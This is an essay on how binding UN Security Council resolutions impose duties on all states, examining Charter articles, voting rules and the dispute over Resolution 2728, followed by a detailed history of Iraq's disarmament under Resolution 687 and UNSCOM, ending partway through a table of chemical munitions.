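# Binding UN Security Council Resolutions as a Fast Route to International Obligations on New Threats

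## How a Security Council decision binds states

The United Nations Security Council is the fifteen-member body to which UN members have given the main responsibility for international peace and security. It can impose a legal duty on every UN member with a single vote, and no other international body can do that across such a wide range of issues. States ordinarily take on new obligations by treaty. Governments negotiate and sign a text, then ratify it by confirming their consent through their own constitutional procedures. A treaty binds only the states that join it, whereas a binding Council decision applies to all UN members without ratification, and none can opt out.

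The Council has used this power mostly in enforcement resolutions, which target a particular state or situation. The best-known case in disarmament is Resolution 687 (1991), which ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. On a few occasions the Council has passed legislative resolutions, which lay general duties on all states, with no end date and no tie to one conflict. Resolution 1373 (2001) did this for terrorism, and Resolution 1540 (2004) did it for the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state actors, meaning persons or groups not acting under any state's lawful authority. Lawyers disagree about whether the Council may legislate, but the record of these resolutions is the main evidence on how fast governments could set common rules for a newer danger, such as artificial intelligence, and how far states would obey them.

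### From a threat to a duty

Every state that joins the UN accepts its founding treaty, the United Nations Charter of 1945, and so gives general consent in advance to be bound by Security Council decisions. In Article 24, members agree that the Council acts on their behalf in keeping the peace, to ensure "prompt and effective action". In Article 25, they agree "to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". The binding parts of a resolution are those that fall under this promise. One resolution can contain both binding paragraphs and mere appeals, so calling a whole resolution binding is a little loose, though nearly everyone does it.

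Before the Security Council can use its strongest powers, those in Chapter VII of the Charter, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter defines none of these terms, and no court has to approve the finding. "Threat to the peace" is the broadest of the three, and the Council has stretched it the furthest. In September 2014 the Council determined that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was such a threat, within a month of receiving a joint request for coordinated international action (Wang, 2025, *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*). An Article 39 finding allows the Council to order measures but does not itself impose any. In the Ebola case the Council issued no Chapter VII orders and only urged states to help and to keep their borders open.

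Once it has made the finding, the Council can choose from three articles:

- Under Article 40 it can call on the parties to comply with provisional measures, a ceasefire for instance, to stop things getting worse while it considers what to do.
- Under Article 41 it can order measures short of force. The article mentions cutting economic relations, transport, communications and diplomatic ties, but introduces them with the words "may include", so the list is open. In 1995 the appeal judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the Council had itself created, held that Article 41 covered even the creation of a court.
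- Under Article 42 it can turn to armed force if it considers that Article 41 measures would fail or have failed. The drafters expected members to place troops at the Council's disposal by special agreement under Article 43. No state ever concluded one, and in practice the Council authorises willing states to act.

Article 48 lets the Council decide whether all members or only some must carry out a measure. Under Article 103, members' Charter obligations, including those under Article 25, prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. The International Court of Justice applied this rule to a Council decision in 1992. Libya wanted to deal at home with two of its nationals accused of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, as a 1971 aviation treaty appeared to allow, but the Council had decided that Libya must meet British and American requests to surrender them.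 The Court declined to give Libya interim protection under the treaty because, on a preliminary view, the Council's decision took priority.

All of these duties fall on states. A Council decision affects a bank, a laboratory or a software company only when its own government acts on it. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that each member state has to apply Council sanctions nationally and report back on what it has done. Some governments already have a law for this. In the United States, the UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the president apply Article 41 measures by order, and Britain has had its own law since 1946. Where there is no such law, or existing law does not cover what the Council asks for, parliament has to legislate, and this step usually takes the most time.

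### Nine votes and no veto

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Each of the fifteen has one vote. Under Article 27, procedural decisions, such as adding a subject to the agenda, need nine votes from any members. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which is the source of the veto.

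Read literally, the phrase requires all five permanent members to vote yes. South Africa argued this when it challenged a 1970 resolution on which two of them had abstained. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), an advisory opinion that lawyers call the Namibia opinion. The judges found that Council presidents and members had for many years consistently treated a permanent member's voluntary abstention as no bar to adoption, and that UN members generally had accepted the practice. A permanent member therefore has to vote against a text to block it. Much of the Council's output depends on this reading, because a permanent member that dislikes a text can abstain to put that on record and still let the text pass.

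A text needs nine votes to pass, so any seven members can defeat it without a veto by withholding their support. In March 2024 Russia proposed an amendment to a draft on Gaza. Three members voted for it, the United States voted against and eleven abstained. The amendment was six votes short, so the American vote made no legal difference.

Article 27 of the Charter partly bars a state from voting on measures against itself. A party to a dispute must abstain, but only from decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under a related provision on regional settlement. The rule does not cover Chapter VII, so a permanent member may veto sanctions or force directed at itself. This omission was deliberate, because the great powers of 1945 would not join an organisation that could take enforcement action against them. The smaller states at the founding conference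 accepted the veto to secure the great powers' membership. The Namibia opinion narrowed the bar further by holding that it applies only if the Council has first determined that a dispute exists and that the member is a party to it. Namibia had been on the agenda as a "situation", and South Africa had not objected at the time.

A vote on 12 March 2026 shows how little the abstention clause constrains states. The Council adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's strikes on Gulf states and Jordan, by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The United States was bombing Iran at the time and held the Council's presidency that month. Safia Southey notes in *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the United States had no formal duty to abstain because the sponsors had used language close to Chapter VII. In her view, this left a party judging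 its own case. That is a fair complaint about the Charter, but the vote was not irregular.

### Telling an order from an appeal

The Namibia opinion is also the starting point for deciding which paragraphs of a resolution bind states. South Africa had governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate. The General Assembly terminated the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In Resolution 276 (1970), the Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal and, in paragraph 5, called upon all states to refrain from dealings with South Africa inconsistent with that declaration. The resolution did not mention Chapter VII. The Council then asked the Court what legal consequences followed for other states.

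One argument against a binding reading was that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The Court replied that the promise in Article 25 extends to "the decisions of the Security Council" without qualification, and that the article stands next to Article 24, among the Council's general functions, rather than in Chapter VII. It added that Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement decisions binding, so Article 25 would be superfluous if it covered only those.

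The other argument was that the Council's wording only urged states to act. The Court responded with a test that lawyers still use. Whether the Council has used its power to bind must be decided case by case, based on the resolution's terms, the discussions leading to it, the Charter provisions invoked and any other circumstances that help. The Court noted that an earlier resolution on the same subject had recalled members' obligations under Article 25, and concluded that the "calls upon" paragraph was binding. By eleven votes to four, it advised that UN members had to recognise that South Africa's presence was illegal and avoid dealings that implied otherwise. The duty extended to states that had voted against the resolution and to states with no seat on the Council.

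The verb is evidence of whether a provision is binding, but other evidence sometimes outweighs it. In practice, the verbs are a decent guide. "Decides" signals a duty, particularly after the words "acting under Chapter VII", while "urges", "encourages" and usually "calls upon" signal an appeal. "Demands" lies in between, and its use caused a public dispute in 2024.

On 25 March 2024, after 171 days of war in Gaza, the Council adopted Resolution 2728 by fourteen votes, with the United States abstaining. The text demanded an immediate ceasefire for the month of Ramadan and the immediate and unconditional release of all hostages. The United Nations' *Security Council Demands Immediate Ceasefire in Gaza for Month of Ramadan* (2024) records that the American representative called it a "non-binding resolution" in the meeting. South Korea, which had voted in favour, noted that the text was not explicitly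 coercive under Chapter VII, and its representative afterwards pointed to the absence of the word "decides". The word does occur once, in the closing line, where the Council "decides to remain actively seized of the matter" (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution 2728*, 2024), but this is a stock phrase that keeps a subject on the agenda and does not order anyone to do anything.

The same day, Hannah Birkenkötter argued in Verfassungsblog's *Why Today’s UN Security Council Resolution Demanding an Immediate Ceasefire* (2024) that the resolution was binding. The Namibia opinion answers the Chapter VII objection, because it held that Council decisions can bind states outside that chapter. She also defends the verb "demands". The Council can itself decide to send observers, but only the fighting parties can carry out a ceasefire, so a demand is the natural way to order one. And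 if "calls upon" bound states in 1971, it is hard to see why the stronger "demands" should not.

The lawyer Eran Sthoeger took the opposite view in Responsible Statecraft's *What makes a UN decision binding?*. He argues that when the Council wants to leave no doubt, it refers to Chapter VII, makes an Article 39 finding and writes "decides", and that Resolution 2728 had none of these. Asli Bâli of Yale Law School replied in the same article that in Resolution 678 (1990) the Council "demanded" that Iraq comply with its earlier resolutions, and war followed when Iraq did not. That precedent is weaker than it looks because the Council adopted Resolution 678 expressly under Chapter VII, and the sentence containing the demand also contains the word "decides".

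The binding reading seems the better one, though the Court's test does not support it as easily as Birkenkötter suggests. The test takes account of the Council's discussions, which were mixed. Wang lists China, Slovenia, Sierra Leone and Yemen as having confirmed in the Council that the resolution bound the parties. Yet according to the United Nations summary of the meeting, Yemen's representative, speaking for the Arab states, described the text as a first step "leading to a binding resolution". No court has ruled on the question, and American practice has not settled it. Southey notes that the operative verb in the 2026 resolution on Iran, which Washington supported, is again "demands", and argues that the United States cannot treat that text as authoritative while holding to its 2024 position.

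Precise wording matters when states are meant to obey a resolution quickly, because a government that dislikes a duty will use any gap in the text. An Article 39 finding, the words "acting under Chapter VII" and the verb "decides" close the obvious gaps, but each makes the resolution harder to get past a reluctant permanent member.

### Who writes the text, and who follows it up

The Charter has almost no rules on drafting. Article 30 leaves procedure to the Council, which mostly follows custom. One member or a small group, known as the penholder, takes the lead on a subject and writes the first draft. On many subjects this has been France, the United Kingdom or the United States, but any member can do it. The penholder circulates the draft, the members' experts negotiate it line by line in private, and harder points go up to ambassadors and then to capitals. When the penholder thinks the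 text is ready, the secretariat prints it in blue ink to show that a vote can follow, usually within a day or so. The permanent members have often settled the substance among themselves before the elected members see a draft.

Resolution 2728, by contrast, was written by the ten elected members, and Mozambique introduced it on their behalf. South Korea's representative called it the first adopted text on a regional conflict to come from the elected members. Russia complained that it had learned only about an hour before the meeting of a proposal to weaken the word "permanent", which described the ceasefire to follow Ramadan. The final text uses "lasting" instead. Russia proposed an amendment to restore "permanent", and when it failed, Russia still voted for the resolution.

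When Council members cannot agree on a resolution, they sometimes settle for a presidential statement, which all fifteen accept and the Council's president reads out. States do not normally treat these statements as binding.

Article 29 allows the Council to create subsidiary bodies to oversee a binding resolution. The Council usually creates a committee of all fifteen of its members, often chaired by an elected member's ambassador and helped by a panel of outside experts. Committees collect states' reports, handle requests for exemptions and, under sanctions, keep the list of people and companies whose assets states must freeze. They decide by consensus. For routine business, the chair circulates a proposal with a deadline, and it passes if nobody objects in time. Any one member can therefore block a committee decision, which gives elected members a power close to the veto they lack in the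 Council. A committee cannot add to the duties in the resolution. If a state ignores the committee, it can only report to the Council, where the ordinary voting rules apply.

### Measuring speed

The speed of a binding resolution can be measured over two intervals. Time to adoption runs from the event or proposal that prompted the resolution to the vote. Time to compliance runs from the vote until states have done what the resolution requires. The two can differ greatly. The Council first called on South Africa to leave Namibia in March 1969, and later that year set a deadline of 4 October. The Court confirmed the duty to leave in 1971, but Namibia did not become independent until March 1990, twenty-one years after the first call. In Gaza, the Council took 171 days to adopt a resolution for a ceasefire covering the remaining fifteen days of Ramadan. Fighting continued throughout those days,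 and a ceasefire did not take hold until January 2025.

The natural comparison for a Council decision is a treaty on a similar subject, usually the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. A dedicated working group began in Geneva in 1980, and negotiators finished the text in 1992. States began signing in January 1993, and the convention entered into force in 1997, after sixty-five of them had ratified it and about seventeen years after the working group began. It now has 193 member states, according to Wasil and colleagues, which makes it nearly universal. START II, a treaty between the United States and Russia on cutting nuclear arsenals, never entered into force, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, open for signature since 1996, still has not. A Council vote replaces the long negotiation among all states and the wait for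 ratifications, but it does not shorten the work of writing national laws, which a treaty also requires.

A treaty need not take seventeen years, however. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later, on 26 September, a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency's member states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It entered into force on 27 October. Several things made this speed possible. The agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before, which gave the drafters a starting point. The duty was also narrow. A state that has a nuclear accident likely to spread radioactive material abroad must promptly tell the countries that may be affected, but it does not have to open factories to inspectors or destroy stockpiles. Finally, the convention needed only three states to accept it, and it took effect thirty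 days after the third did.

A treaty therefore compares better with a Council decision than the chemical weapons case suggests, at least for a modest duty agreed soon after a shock. In October, the 1986 convention bound only the few states that had already consented, whereas a Council decision would have bound every UN member at once. But the Soviet Union, whose silence in the days after the explosion was the reason for the convention, could have vetoed such a decision, while it signed the treaty on the first day.

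## Disarming Iraq under Resolution 687, 1990–2004

No permanent member wanted to protect Iraq in 1990, whereas the Soviet Union could have vetoed any order about Chernobyl four years earlier. Iraqi troops entered Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Security Council adopted Resolution 660 the same day. Citing Articles 39 and 40 of the Charter, the Council found a breach of the peace and demanded that Iraq withdraw immediately and unconditionally. Fourteen members voted in favour, and Yemen, the only Arab state on the Council, did not vote. On 6 August the Council passed Resolution 661 by thirteen votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. It ordered all states to stop trading with Iraq and occupied Kuwait, except in medicine and, in humanitarian circumstances, food, and it created a committee to oversee the embargo.

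Other states complied with the embargo within weeks. Turkey and Saudi Arabia closed the pipelines that carried most of Iraq's oil, and in December the director of the CIA told Congress that the embargo had stopped 97 per cent of Iraqi exports. But Iraq stayed in Kuwait, and on 29 November the Council authorised the states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. A coalition led by the United States then drove the Iraqi army out in six weeks of war and stopped fighting on 28 February.

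### The terms of the ceasefire

The Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, thirty-four days after the fighting stopped. Twelve members voted for it and Cuba against, while Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The text of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* deals with Kuwait's border, compensation, missing prisoners and terrorism as well as weapons. In the weapons section the Council avoided the loose verbs that have caused disputes elsewhere. Acting under Chapter VII, it "decides" that Iraq "shall unconditionally accept" the elimination of two categories of weapon while international inspectors watch, whether by destroying them, taking them away or making them unusable:

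- all chemical and biological weapons, with their stocks of agent, components, laboratories and factories
- all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, with their launchers, major parts and repair and production plants

Iraq also had to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to place all material usable in them under the exclusive control of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But the Council only invited Iraq to ratify the treaty banning biological weapons, presumably because joining a treaty is meant to be voluntary.

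The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), a new body led by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear side. Only UNSCOM could designate sites for inspection that Iraq had not declared, including nuclear ones. This was a sensible precaution, since the IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared reactors for years without finding the weapons programme next to them.

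The drafters expected to finish within months. The table sets their main deadlines against what happened.

| Deadline | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (18 April 1991) | Iraq declares the locations, amounts and types of all banned items | Iraq filed on the last day and left out most of its missiles and its whole biological programme |
| 45 days (18 May 1991) | The Secretary-General and the IAEA submit plans for inspection and destruction | The Council approved the plans on 17 June |
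| 45 days after approval (1 August 1991) | Iraq hands over chemical and biological weapons and destroys its missiles; the IAEA carries out its plan | UNSCOM finished destroying the declared chemical stock in June 1994 and the main biological plant in 1996 |
| 120 days (1 August 1991) | The Secretary-General and the IAEA submit plans for long-term monitoring | The Council approved them on 11 October 1991; Iraq accepted them on 26 November 1993 |

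The Secretary-General also had three days to propose an observer force for the border, thirty to design a fund that would compensate Iraq's victims out of its oil revenue, and sixty to draft guidelines for the arms embargo.

Iraq accepted Resolution 687 on 6 April 1991, though its foreign minister called it "unjust" in the acceptance letter. A binding decision does not need its target's consent, but the Council had made the formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving notice of acceptance. Iraq had little choice. Coalition troops still held part of southern Iraq, and under the resolution they would leave only after UN observers had deployed. No later target of a Council disarmament order, including Syria in 2013, has been in such a weak position when it agreed.

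### Declarations, searches and seized documents

Iraq was to disclose what it had, UNSCOM was to check the disclosure, and the two would then destroy the banned items under supervision. Most of the trouble came from the disclosure. According to the United Nations chronology of the inspections, Iraq's April declaration listed 53 long-range missiles and some chemical weapons and denied any biological weapons programme. An exchange of letters in May settled the inspectors' privileges and immunities, and UNSCOM began its first chemical inspection on 9 June.

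The early nuclear searches depended heavily on information from outside Iraq. The IAEA Bulletin recalls that national governments held the little evidence available and passed on sanitised versions. On that basis the IAEA team looked for a centrifuge enrichment plant and for the highly enriched fuel of two research reactors, which it feared Iraq had hidden. The larger discovery was Iraq's calutrons, large electromagnets that separate uranium isotopes. When inspectors tried to intercept lorries carrying calutrons between 23 and 28 June, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots into the air to keep the inspectors away. The Council's president deplored the incident in a statement, and the Secretary-General sent a high-level mission to Baghdad. On 7 July Iraq issued a revised declaration that admitted part of the programme. It still denied the purpose of Al Atheer, the plant where it meant to design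 and build the bomb, according to a later IAEA report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

This dependence on national intelligence let Iraq call the inspectors spies. According to PBS, many observers trace UNSCOM's reliance on member states' spy agencies to that first summer. The agencies had satellites, aircraft and defectors, and UNSCOM would have found much less without them. But in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership.

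In Resolution 707 of 15 August 1991, the Council demanded "full, final and complete" disclosures, unconditional access to sites and records, and free use of inspection aircraft. In late September, a 44-person team under the American inspector David Kay found the records of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in Baghdad. Iraqi officials took back one set of papers. When the inspectors refused to give up a second, soldiers surrounded them in the car park and kept them there for four days. The Los Angeles Times' *Dogged Nuclear Inspectors in Global Spotlight* (1991) described Iraq and the United States as edging towards armed confrontation.

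The siege ended after the Council's president threatened enforcement action in a statement. In a small concession to Iraq, Kay signed an agreement to inventory the material, and Ekéus said the team would give the Iraqis copies of the documents and videotapes (Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors*). The team left with 25,000 pages, 19 hours of videotape and more than 700 rolls of film. Kay told the *Los Angeles Times* (1991) that the sites were better than any he had seen in Europe or North America.

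Resolution 715, of 11 October 1991, approved plans for permanent monitoring of factories and laboratories that could serve either civilian or military ends. Iraq called the plans unlawful and rejected them for two years. Monitoring involved remote-controlled cameras, repeat visits and aerial surveillance, all of which led to disputes. In the summer of 1993, for example, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM install cameras at two missile engine test stands until the Council warned of serious consequences. In November 1995 Jordan intercepted a large shipment of missile components bound for Iraq, and UNSCOM then pulled similar parts out of the Tigris. These finds gave the Council reason to add a system for tracking imports of dual-use equipment in 1996. Anyone drafting inspections of AI facilities would face the same difficulty, because the machines there can also serve either civilian or military ends.

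Visits without notice were the commission's best tool, and Iraq learned to make them less effective by delaying inspectors. In July 1992 it kept a team out of the Ministry of Agriculture for more than three weeks, and the evidence found afterwards was consistent with files having been removed in the meantime. In March 1996 inspectors waited up to seventeen hours to enter some sites. In September 1997, while waiting outside another site, they filmed Iraqis burning documents and emptying cans of ash into a river. Ekéus had agreed to special procedures for "sensitive sites" in June 1996. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, this was a compromise that the United States and other allies considered a concession. Iraq later added eight presidential compounds to the places it would not open.

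### What the inspectors destroyed and what they missed

Despite all this, the inspectors had destroyed a great deal by March 1998. UNSCOM (1998) listed 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of precursor chemicals. The main operation to destroy chemical weapons took two years and some 100 experts from 23 countries, according to a contemporary UN account, *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed*. The IAEA supervised the demolition of the nuclear site at Al Atheer and shipped the reactor fuel out of the country in 1991 and 1994.

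The missile accounts are the most complete because the Soviet Union, which supplied the missiles, gave UNSCOM its delivery records and serial numbers. Iraq had imported 819 missiles that fell under the ban. It had fired 516 in its war with Iran and 93 in the Gulf War, and used 77 in tests and training. That left 133 in April 1991. Iraq declared 48 and hid 85, nearly two-thirds of its operational force. In November 1997 the commission's members said they were satisfied that they had accounted for 817 of the 819. These figures come from UNSCOM's final accounting, which the Slovenian and Dutch ambassadors sent to the Council with their *Letter Dated 27 January 1999* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999).

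In March 1992 Iraq told UNSCOM that it had secretly destroyed the 85 missiles the previous summer, together with more than 130 warheads and eight launchers. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the official investigation into the 2003 war, dates the decision to late June 1991, when inspectors were pursuing the calutrons. Iraq also claimed that it had not fully recorded the destruction. Iraq had done much of what the Council wanted, but the resolution required international supervision, and acting in secret both broke that requirement and made the destruction hard to prove. Inspectors spent the next seven years digging up fragments and counting engine parts.

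Inspectors failed to uncover Iraq's biological weapons programme for four years. Iraq admitted only to "defensive" research while it enlarged its main plant at Al Hakam, which it presented as a maker of biopesticides and animal feed. UNSCOM compared what Iraq had bought with what it could show it had used, and in April 1995 reported a high risk that the missing materials had gone into biological warfare agents. Confronted with the evidence, Iraq conceded on 1 July that it had run an offensive programme, though it still denied loading any weapons.

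Five weeks later General Hussein Kamel, who had directed all of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment and handed over a large cache of papers, which it said he had hidden on a chicken farm. It admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and it disclosed more about the nerve agent VX. It also revealed that after invading Kuwait it had started a crash programme to build a nuclear weapon from the enriched uranium in reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards.

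The inspectors had forced the central admission before Kamel fled, although his flight often gets the whole credit. But UNSCOM conceded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it until August 1995, and it had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Council. From then on it stopped taking Iraq's declarations at face value. In May and June 1996 it supervised the demolition of Al Hakam.

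### Sanctions that one vote could prolong

Resolution 687 also set the terms for lifting the embargo of August 1990, with no end date and with different conditions for Iraq's exports and imports. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would lapse once the Council had set up the compensation programme and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", a much vaguer test.

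"Council agreement" means a decision, which any permanent member could veto. When a measure has no end date, one permanent member can therefore keep it in force by vetoing its termination, even if the other fourteen members would no longer adopt it. Lawyers call this the reverse veto. Nobody had to cast a veto to keep the Iraq sanctions in place. Reviews repeatedly ended without change because the United States, usually with Britain, would not have agreed to one. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said publicly that Washington did not accept that compliance on weapons should be enough to end the sanctions. This position went beyond paragraph 22 and gave Iraq less reason to comply.

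Ordinary Iraqis suffered most from the sanctions. Before 1990 the country had imported most of its food and paid for it with oil. A UN mission that visited in March 1991 called the effects of the bombing on infrastructure "near-apocalyptic", and the embargo then deprived Iraq of the income to repair its power stations, waterworks and sewers. The Council exempted food and medicine, but without export income Iraq could buy little of either. In August 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell $1.6 billion of oil under UN control to pay for relief. The government refused on grounds of sovereignty. It accepted a larger version, the oil-for-food programme, in 1996, and the first food under it arrived in March 1997. The Iraqi government therefore shares the blame for at least five years of the shortages.

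The number of deaths caused by the sanctions is still disputed. In 1999 UNICEF reported, from a survey conducted with the Iraqi authorities, that the death rate of children under five in the centre and south of the country had more than doubled since the 1980s. The widely repeated figure of half a million dead children comes from this survey. Surveys conducted after 2003 found no such rise, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the Iraqi government had rigged the 1999 data. The half-million figure should therefore not be used, but the hardship was severe enough that two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian programme in Iraq, Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, resigned in protest.

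Relief goods also had to pass the sanctions committee, where any one member could put a contract on hold. By early 2002 such holds, most of them American, had stopped goods worth around $5 billion. The United States argued that pumps, chemicals and vehicles could be used in weapons programmes, which was true of some of them.

An end date would also have been risky. If the Council had set the sanctions to expire every year unless renewed, Russia or France could have let the embargo lapse before anyone had proof of the biological weapons. By 1994 both were pressing for relief, and UNSCOM was reporting progress in terms it later had to withdraw. When the Council drafts a measure, it must choose whether a single permanent member will be able to end it by vetoing renewal or prolong it by vetoing termination. After the Iraqi experience, the Council usually put time limits on new sanctions. Its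 legislative resolutions on terrorism and weapons remained open-ended, and ending them would need the assent of all five permanent members.

The Council's third option was to let an inspector's report end a sanction without a vote, which it did once against Iraq. In November 1997, Resolution 1137 barred certain Iraqi officials from travelling and provided that the ban would end one day after UNSCOM's chairman reported proper access to sites. He reported this in May 1998, and the ban ended. The Council could leave the decision to an inspector because the sanction was small and the condition was easy to observe. The United States would have been less likely to accept such a clause for Iraq's entire oil trade.

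### The Council divides

In the first years the Council was united and expressed its position mostly through statements by its president. France joined the United States and Britain in bombing sites in southern Iraq in January 1993, after Iraq had barred UNSCOM's aircraft. This unity weakened as the easier disarmament work was completed. Late in 1996 UNSCOM began investigating Iraq's concealment system, using American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft among other means, and some permanent members grew uneasy about the commission's methods and the risk of an American attack. France and Russia also had large commercial interests in Iraq, including old debts and prospective oil contracts.

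On 23 October 1997 the Council threatened further sanctions in Resolution 1134, with China, France, Russia and two elected members abstaining. Six days later Iraq announced it would no longer deal with American inspectors and demanded they leave. Baghdad probably took the abstentions as an invitation to defy the Council. UNSCOM withdrew most of its staff in November and returned after Russia brokered an agreement.

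That gap was a modest test of how much a short absence of inspectors mattered. The United Nations' *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in Proscribed Activities* (1997) reports that, after more than forty inspections, the IAEA concluded that banned nuclear work during its 23 days away was "highly unlikely" and that nobody had diverted relevant equipment. A nuclear programme needs large plants and rare materials, so three weeks without inspectors would have been more useful to someone making biological agents in a few fermenters or hiding documents.

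In February 1998, with American forces gathering in the Gulf, Secretary-General Kofi Annan travelled to Baghdad and obtained a signed promise of access, including to the eight presidential compounds. Inspectors had entered all of them by early April, but the larger dispute over proof continued. In August Iraq declared that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had banned items or certify that it had none. The commission answered that the Council had put the duty of disclosure on Iraq, which controlled the evidence. The commission had some grounds for doubting Iraq's account. In July an inspector had found an Iraqi document on the use of chemical bombs in the 1980s, which implied that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer than it claimed. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector's hands and did not return it.

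Both positions had merit. Inspectors cannot certify a claim they have no means of checking, particularly when the government making it has lied for years. But a state that has destroyed its records along with its weapons cannot provide complete proof, however sincerely it tries. In 1998 the IAEA reported no remaining capacity in Iraq to produce weapon-usable nuclear material in meaningful amounts, but cautioned that "some uncertainty was inevitable" in any countrywide search for things that are easy to hide. Paragraph 22 did not specify how much uncertainty the Council should accept, so each member could set its own standard.

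Iraq suspended cooperation in August 1998. In September the Council unanimously condemned this in Resolution 1194 and stopped its sanctions reviews until the inspectors could work again (UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*). This removed Iraq's last incentive to resume cooperation. Iraq ended all cooperation at the end of October. The inspectors returned briefly in November and left on 16 December. That night the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes, without a new Council decision. Russia, China and France objected, and Iraq did not let the inspectors back in. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) judged that the operation had put an end to UNSCOM. In March 1999 a UN panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim found that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons has been eliminated" while important questions remained (Inter Press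 Service).

The Council needed a year to agree on a successor to UNSCOM. Resolution 1284, of 17 December 1999, created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) by eleven votes to none, with China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstaining. In a new offer to Iraq, the Council said it intended to suspend the civilian sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated for 120 days after the monitoring system was working again. Each renewal would have needed a new decision, so any permanent member could have restored the embargo by vetoing an extension. Iraq rejected the offer for nearly three years.

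### The end of inspection and the return to war

The prospect of invasion brought inspectors back to Iraq. The Council adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November 2002, and UNMOVIC began work before the end of the month. It grouped the unresolved questions about Iraq's weapons into 29 "clusters", each with suggestions for how Iraq could resolve it (UNMOVIC). It also found that a new missile, the Al Samud II, exceeded the permitted range, and began destroying the stock in early March 2003. The task was unfinished when the inspectors left later that month, before the American and British invasion.

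The invaders' legal case rested on another measure without an end date, the Council's 1990 authorisation of force to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region. Washington and London argued that Resolution 687 had only suspended this authorisation, and that Iraq's material breach of the ceasefire revived it. Opponents cited the resolution's last paragraph, in which the Council undertook to take "such further steps as may be required" itself. The opponents have the better reading, because the Council had made the ceasefire and kept its enforcement for itself, and in early 2003 a majority of its members would not vote for war. The revival argument has persisted since the war, though, and it gives reluctant members a reason to put expiry dates on any authority to use force.

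On 22 May 2003, two months after the invasion, the Council adopted Resolution 1483, which lifted the civilian sanctions after twelve years and nine months.

### Who disarmed Iraq

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, made up of more than a thousand mostly American and British specialists, searched Iraq and interrogated its former leaders. In *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and the chapters that follow it, the group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no sign that Iraq had kept Scud-type missiles after that year. Iraq had probably destroyed its hidden biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it gave up the biological programme around the end of 1995. The group also judged that Saddam Hussein meant to revive his weapons once sanctions ended. This judgement is weaker than the others because the group found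 no written plan and relied heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution.

Judged by the weapons alone, Iraq therefore complied sooner than anyone outside the country knew. The Scud-type missiles and the hidden chemical weapons were gone by the end of 1991. The declared chemical weapons, which included most of the filled munitions, took until June 1994, and the biological programme lasted roughly five years. Iraq never fulfilled its duty to disclose everything and destroy it under supervision, partly for a reason unrelated to the Council. Saddam told his interrogators that he had deliberately left it unclear whether Iraq still had the weapons in order to deter Iran, according to the excerpts in the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004).

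Iraq's declarations on chemical munitions allow an estimate of how much of this the resolution achieved and how much came from the war. The figures below, taken from those declarations as set out in UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme*, cover the 127,941 munitions that Iraq said it held in January 1991, at the start of the war.

| Fate of the munitions | Filled | Empty |
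|---|---|---|
| Destroyed in the war | 5,498 | 36,500 |
| Destroyed secretly by Iraq afterwards | 854 | 28,808 |
| Left after the war | 22,263 | 34,018 |
| Part of those left that Iraq destroyed under UNSCOM supervision | 21,825 | 18,223 |

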